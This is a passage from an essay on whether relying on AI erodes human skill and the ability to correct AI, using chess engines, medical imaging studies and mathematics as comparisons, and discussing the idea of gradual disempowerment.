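The larger worry is that people will gradually lose the ability to do without AI or to notice when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which handing over one task makes working alone feel harder by comparison, so people become more likely to hand over the next. They connect this to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose their influence through many small changes that each seem harmless. If a whole profession stopped practising, few people would be left who could take over from a failing AI or train their successors.

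Some evidence fits the beginning of this process. Chess students with the button asked for help increasingly often, and Contractor and Reyes cite a study that suggests endoscopists lost skill after routinely using AI. But the chess students still improved, and the endoscopy study was observational. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped customer-support workers learn. Experiments that last 15 minutes or even twelve weeks can't show what happens to a profession over decades.

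The record in chess is longer and mostly reassuring about unaided skill. Two decades after engines overtook the best players, people still become grandmasters, often at a younger age than before.

The ban on engines is probably an important reason, because a player who can't play well without one loses games and soon finds out. In tournaments where people could use engines, a higher chess rating no longer made them more likely to win. If all chess had worked that way, young players would have had much less reason to spend years learning to calculate. But nobody has observed what happens when all chess allows engines, and professional Go doesn't offer a comparison because it also bans programs during games.

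The ban can't be the whole explanation, though. Students in the twelve-week course knew they would have no button in real games, but they relied on it anyway. People also keep playing chess because they enjoy it and spectators want to watch people compete, whereas few would keep reading X-rays for enjoyment if an AI did it better.

Other professions can copy part of chess's arrangement without giving up the benefits of AI. A radiologist who works without an AI that outperforms them may harm a patient, whereas a grandmaster who misses the best move harms nobody outside the game. Hospitals could instead test radiologists on old cases with known outcomes, and schools can set exams without AI. The Agarwal team's proposal to divide cases between AI and radiologists would also keep radiologists in practice, though mainly on the cases they still received.

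Grandmasters have kept their skill but can no longer correct an engine, and banning engines during games doesn't change that. This inability does little harm in chess, because anyone can test an engine by having it play thousands of games. An AI that recommends a medical policy or a business strategy can't be tested so quickly, and by the time its mistakes become clear, the people who relied on it may have no alternative ready.

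Mathematics is better placed in this respect, because people can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. But this is true only if enough people still understand the field, so STOC has good reason to care whether authors can explain their papers.
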